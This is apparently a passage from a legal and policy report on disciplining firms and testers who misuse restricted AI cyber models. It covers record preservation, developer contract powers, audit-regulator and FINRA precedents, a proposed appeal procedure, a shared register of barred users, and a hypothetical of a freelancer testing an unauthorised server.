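The security department should also commission its own report on the breach. It needs one to make repairs, and without one the lawyers' report would look like the ordinary business document. Producing both reports duplicates some work, and a small hospital that can't afford this may reasonably decide to pay for one good investigation and accept that the patients will see the report.

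The firm should keep the two jobs in separate workspaces, with separate logins for the agents, and treat each kind of record according to how well the law is likely to protect it:

| Record | Likely protection | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's existing network records | None | Preserve the originals and work on copies |
| Prompts and answers from the lawyers' investigation | Work product, if the lawyers directed the work because of expected claims | Store them apart and give access only to the lawyers' team |
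| A log of agents' actions in that investigation | Uncertain, and patients may show a need for it | Record facts and leave out legal theories |
| Prompts, logs and report from the simulated attack | Probably none | Write them on the assumption that a court will read them |
| A report to the developer about suspected misuse | Probably none | Give the account, time and job number, and leave out advice |

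Once the hospital expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and so does the firm on its behalf. This duty covers prompts and logs like any other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), and a customer who can retrieve them from a developer's system probably has to preserve them. The firm should suspend its routine 30-day deletion of prompts for both jobs and export any records that only the developer holds before the developer deletes them. If the account has zero data retention, the firm needs to save its own copies from the first day.

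The hospital can preserve a record without giving it to the patients. It can list the protected documents it is withholding and let a judge examine them if the patients object. It can also ask a federal court for an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would let it hand over a disputed log without giving up privilege in that case or in other lawsuits about the same breach.

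## Investigating breaches and disciplining people and firms

When someone misuses a restricted model, the developer can usually act first because it controls the account. Its power comes from its contract with the customer, so it can act much more effectively against the firm that signed than against the people who work there.

### What a developer can do under its contract

OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of its application form, contains the addendum as it stood in August 2026. It allows OpenAI to take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or business. OpenAI can suspend access, ask for more documents, attach new conditions or go to court. The addendum sets no time limit on a suspension and provides no hearing or appeal.

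Giving a false answer on the application form is a material breach, and so is failing to tell OpenAI in writing when an answer is no longer accurate. If the invented testing firm said it would test only its own network and then began testing clients' networks, it would be in breach even if every client had agreed.

The firm must cover OpenAI's losses from misuse without limit, which could ruin the firm. Suppose the firm's ordinary contract limits its liability to $60,000. One of its testers breaks into a supplier's network, and the supplier wins $2 million from OpenAI, which also spends $300,000 on lawyers. The firm would owe OpenAI the full $2.3 million. Government bodies are exempt from this duty if the law forbids them from accepting it.

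Wide discretion to cut off access has a practical justification. A developer that sees an attack in progress has to stop it within minutes, and a detailed explanation could teach the attacker how to avoid detection. But it would also let a developer cut off a firm by mistake, or because the firm had criticised it, and the firm would have little chance of proving either.

OpenAI has no contract with an individual tester, so it cannot fine one. It asks customers on its application form to be willing to provide more information after approval, and it can close the account of a firm that refuses. To make a tester testify or the hospital hand over its records, OpenAI would have to sue and get a court's help. A user banned by OpenAI can also apply to Anthropic the same day.

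### How the US audit regulator disciplines people

A body created by statute can do more. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Audit firms must register with the board, which can also discipline individual accountants even though they do not have to register.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act calls these people "associated persons". They include a firm's partners, accountants and other professional employees. Independent contractors also count if, in connection with an audit report, the firm pays them or they act on its behalf in its work. People who do only clerical tasks do not count. After people leave a firm, the board can still investigate what they did while they were there.

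Under a similar definition for access licences, the testing firm's 12 testers and two freelancers would be associated persons, as would the company abroad if it worked on the job, but the bookkeeper would not. The administrator who creates the accounts might claim to do clerical work, so the definition should explicitly cover account administrators.

Associated persons must testify and produce documents when the board demands it. The board can suspend or bar someone for refusing, without proving the misconduct it was investigating. It can ask outsiders for information, such as the company whose accounts a firm audited, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, can subpoena them. A board for access licences would face the same limit with the hospital. It should not be able to compel anyone to hand over privileged advice.

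The board's sanctions range from censure and compulsory training to fines, suspensions and permanent bars. In 2002 Congress capped fines for an ordinary breach at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm, and fines for a serious breach at $750,000 and $15 million. These limits have since risen with inflation. The board can impose a suspension, a bar or the higher fines only if it finds that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, or was negligent more than once. It can also punish a manager who failed to supervise someone reasonably.

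A barred person may not join another registered firm without the consent of the board or the SEC. A firm that hires the person anyway breaks the law if it knew about the bar or should have known. A similar rule for access licences would stop a barred tester from moving to another licence holder.

The board holds its hearings in private unless it finds a good reason to open them and the parties agree. An appeal to the SEC automatically puts the sanction on hold, and the board cannot publish it until the hold ends. These rules protect innocent accountants from losing clients over unproven charges, but they also give guilty ones a reason to prolong the case. One firm, Gately & Associates, issued at least 29 more audit reports while it contested the board's charges, and investors who relied on those reports did not know about the case. An automatic hold would be worse for access licences, because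 a malicious user could keep using a model during the few months when it was most dangerous.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members to the board in early 2026.

### Limits on discipline without a court

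Brokerage firms in the United States generally must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them, to serve the public. In 2022 a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine Securities over how it had treated customers' money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of violating the panel's order to stop and began a faster process under which FINRA could have expelled the firm immediately.

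In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body may help enforce federal law only under a government agency's supervision, and a later review would do Alpine little good because expulsion would already have destroyed its business. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's proceedings continue. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

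*Alpine* does not stop OpenAI from closing an account, since OpenAI is enforcing its own contract. The ruling would matter if Congress gave a professional body the power to exclude testers from every restricted model. A firm could then argue that a government agency had to review a permanent exclusion before it took effect. The body could reply that the excluded firm could still work with ordinary tools, whereas expulsion would have forced the firm Alpine to close.

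*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits when US agencies can impose fines without a jury trial. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before its own judge, fined him and his firm $300,000 and barred him from much of the industry. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution entitled him to a jury, because the charge closely resembled a common-law fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish. It did not decide whether the SEC could impose the bar without a jury.

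By the same reasoning, an AI regulator would probably need a jury to fine someone for lying on an application, and perhaps for breaking into a network, which resembles trespass. It would have a stronger case for imposing a fine itself, without a jury, when records are missing, because the common law had no equivalent claim.

Later rulings have left the boundary unclear. In 2025 an appeals court in New Orleans threw out a $57 million fine that the FCC had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Courts in New York and Washington upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a phone company could refuse to pay and have a jury trial when the government sued for the money. The Supreme Court took up the conflict in January 2026, and its ruling determines whether an AI regulator could copy the FCC's method. In another 2025 case, an appeals court stopped the Labor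 Department from using its own judges to fine a farm for breaking promises to foreign workers, because the claim resembled breach of contract. A fine for breaking the terms of an access licence might meet the same objection.

The safest design would let the regulator suspend and bar people itself, subject to prompt review, but require it to sue in court for fines. This would make fines slower and rarer, but for a dangerous user, losing access matters more than a fine.

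### Prison and disqualification under the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher penalties in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems that outperform people in most domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such models.

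The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, proposes a maximum of 20 years in prison for "persons" who violate the bill's bans or try to get around them, and compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution and loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

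Other accounts suggest that few employees would risk prison. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who broke the law recklessly. A junior engineer following instructions would then be much less likely to go to prison than the executive who gave them. The News International article *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* adds that individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

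For most employees, disqualification would be a more realistic threat than prison. A criminal court could imprison someone only after finding them guilty beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an agency might be able to disqualify them on weaker evidence. Recklessness is also easier to prove than the actual knowledge that the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule requires. A ten-year ban would end most technical careers, because the field changes every few months. A shorter ban that the person could apply to lift would be fairer to someone who had made one bad decision.

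Senator Bernie Sanders's AI bill would probably not apply to a tester who misused an access licence, because it mainly covers building and releasing models. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. It may do better under the incoming Democratic majority, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, and President Trump could veto it.

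### A fair procedure

Licence holders need to know what will happen after an alert. A developer could use the procedure below under its contract, or a licensing body could use it under a statute.

An alert may come from a filter, a firm's own records, a colleague or the owner of an attacked system. Whoever receives it should first preserve the records, including any due for routine deletion. If the alert concerns a manager, someone other than that manager should handle it.

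The developer can then suspend access while it finds out more. It should suspend one login first, and the whole firm only if the problem seems wider, since a hospital may be relying on the firm's other testers. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York officials could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing if a horse failed a drug test, but that the trainer was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. That ruling binds only governments, but a developer could adopt the same principle by letting an interim suspension lapse after 14 days unless a reviewer renews it.

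The user and the firm should each receive a written notice within two working days. It should state the rule, act, time and system involved, and the most severe penalty they could face, because an honest tester could not rebut a charge as vague as "suspicious activity". The developer may keep the workings of its filters secret, but it should show users their own prompts.

Users also need to see the rest of the evidence against them. The firm may prefer to blame a tester when its own controls failed, so the tester should be able to reply separately, with an adviser the firm did not choose. A short suspension should require only evidence that the breach was more likely than not. A ban of over a year can end a career, so it should require clear and convincing evidence.

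Someone who did not investigate the case should decide it and give written reasons. The penalty should depend on the harm, whether the person acted deliberately, and whether they reported the breach. Carelessness might justify training or a brief suspension, while deliberate misuse could justify a ban from every restricted model.

The appeal should go to a panel outside the developer, with a decision due within 30 days. In the first few days, the panel should decide whether the user can work in the meantime, perhaps with ordinary safeguards. Suspending every sanction during an appeal, as the audit rules do, would be too generous to a dangerous user, but enforcing every sanction would be too harsh on a tester who turned out to be innocent.

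The last step should be to publish a summary of each final decision. This would teach other firms what to avoid and let outsiders see whether the developer treated large and small customers alike. The summary should not name the client, and should name the user only if the penalty is a long ban.

A developer with thousands of customers cannot hold a hearing for every alert, so the full procedure is for contested cases and for suspensions longer than 14 days. Customers will be able to explain many alerts in a short conversation, and some firms will accept a penalty without disputing it.

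### A shared register of barred users

A shared register would stop banned users from moving on to another developer, but it would also spread each developer's mistakes to the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers ban 1,000 people in a year, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 900 rightly banned, 30 per cent apply to another developer, whose checks catch half of them. The other 135 get in. A shared register would keep those 135 out, but it would also shut the 100 wrongly banned people out of every restricted model.

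Now suppose an independent reviewer examines each case before listing it. The reviewer clears 80 of the 100 innocent people but also clears 45 of the 900 guilty ones.

| | Innocent people listed | Guilty people kept out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No register | 0 | 0 |
| Register without review | 100 | 135 |
| Register with review | 20 | about 128 |

The review spares 80 innocent people and lets in about seven guilty ones, which is a good trade unless one of the seven is exceptionally dangerous. In serious cases, other developers could see a warning for 14 days while the review takes place.

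Secret lists can also punish people for doing the right thing. In 2009 British data-protection officials seized a blacklist of more than 3,000 construction workers from an organisation that charged building companies to check names against it. Some workers were on the list because they had raised safety concerns or belonged to a union, and most did not know it existed. A testing firm could use an AI register in the same way, by accusing a whistleblower of misuse. Everyone on the register should therefore be able to see and challenge their entry, and an employer that knowingly makes a false report should lose its licence.

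The register also raises a competition problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals and the register would have them refuse the same people. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private phone lines to a Dallas broker and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange could not claim protection from antitrust law because it had given him no notice or hearing. The Court later said that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an exclusion illegal, but a fair procedure would make the register easier to defend. An independent body should run it, so that neither company can use it against the other's customers.

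The US National Practitioner Data Bank, which records disciplinary action against doctors, is a reasonable model for an AI register. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards. The public cannot look up a doctor by name, and doctors can dispute their entries. The AI register could likewise be open only to developers and licence holders. It should match people by verified identity, since many people share a name, and delete each entry when the ban ends. A ban could still permit particular jobs, as section 43 orders against law firm staff do.

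### A freelancer who goes outside the agreed scope

Suppose OpenAI has agreed in writing that one of the testing firm's freelancers may use a restricted model for the hospital job. The hospital has authorised tests of 60 systems. While tracing the intruders, the freelancer notices that the hospital's staff website connects to a server at an outside blood-testing laboratory. The server is not one of the 60. She runs the model against it anyway, gets past the login page, looks at one screen and leaves without copying anything.

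At 9.10 that evening, the firm's records show a connection to an unlisted address. A manager stops the run, calls OpenAI and warns the laboratory. OpenAI suspends the freelancer's login at 9.30. Its terms would let it suspend the whole firm, but nothing suggests that the other testers took part, and the hospital still needs them.

Two days later she receives a notice that identifies the server, the time and the rule. She was not authorised to test the server, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope.

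She replies that the hospital's network administrator told her on the phone to follow the intruders wherever they had gone, and the administrator confirms this. But the hospital could not give permission to test the laboratory's server, and she cannot blame the agent, because the records show that she typed in the server's address herself. The records also show that she asked one of the firm's managers that afternoon whether the laboratory was in scope, and got no answer.

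The penalty depends on whether she was careless or reckless. Her question shows she knew there was doubt. But the phone call came later, and she could honestly have thought the hospital had settled the matter. The decision-maker finds her careless, suspends her for two months from the night of the incident and requires her to take a short course on authorisation. The firm receives a warning and must block connections to unlisted systems, a measure that would have prevented the incident.

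On appeal, the panel cuts her suspension to one month because the manager had ignored her question. OpenAI publishes a summary without names. She does not go on the shared register, which should be for people who misuse a model deliberately or recklessly, such as by copying patients' results to sell them.

The available penalties would differ with the authority handling the case:

| Authority | The freelancer | The firm |
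|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, under its contract | Can close her login | Can suspend it, or make it pay if the laboratory wins a claim against OpenAI |
| The testing firm | Can end her contract | Can change its own controls |
| A board with the audit regulator's powers | Can censure or fine her, or order training, but cannot suspend her for one careless act | Can censure or fine it, and can punish a manager for poor supervision |
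| A criminal court | Can convict her only if she intentionally entered the server without authorisation | Can convict it only if prosecutors prove that the firm itself committed an offence |

OpenAI can suspend her for a single mistake more freely than the board can, but it has much less power to find out what happened. If she had used her own laptop and refused to hand over its records, OpenAI could only have kept her login closed, whereas the board could have barred her from every licensed firm for refusing.
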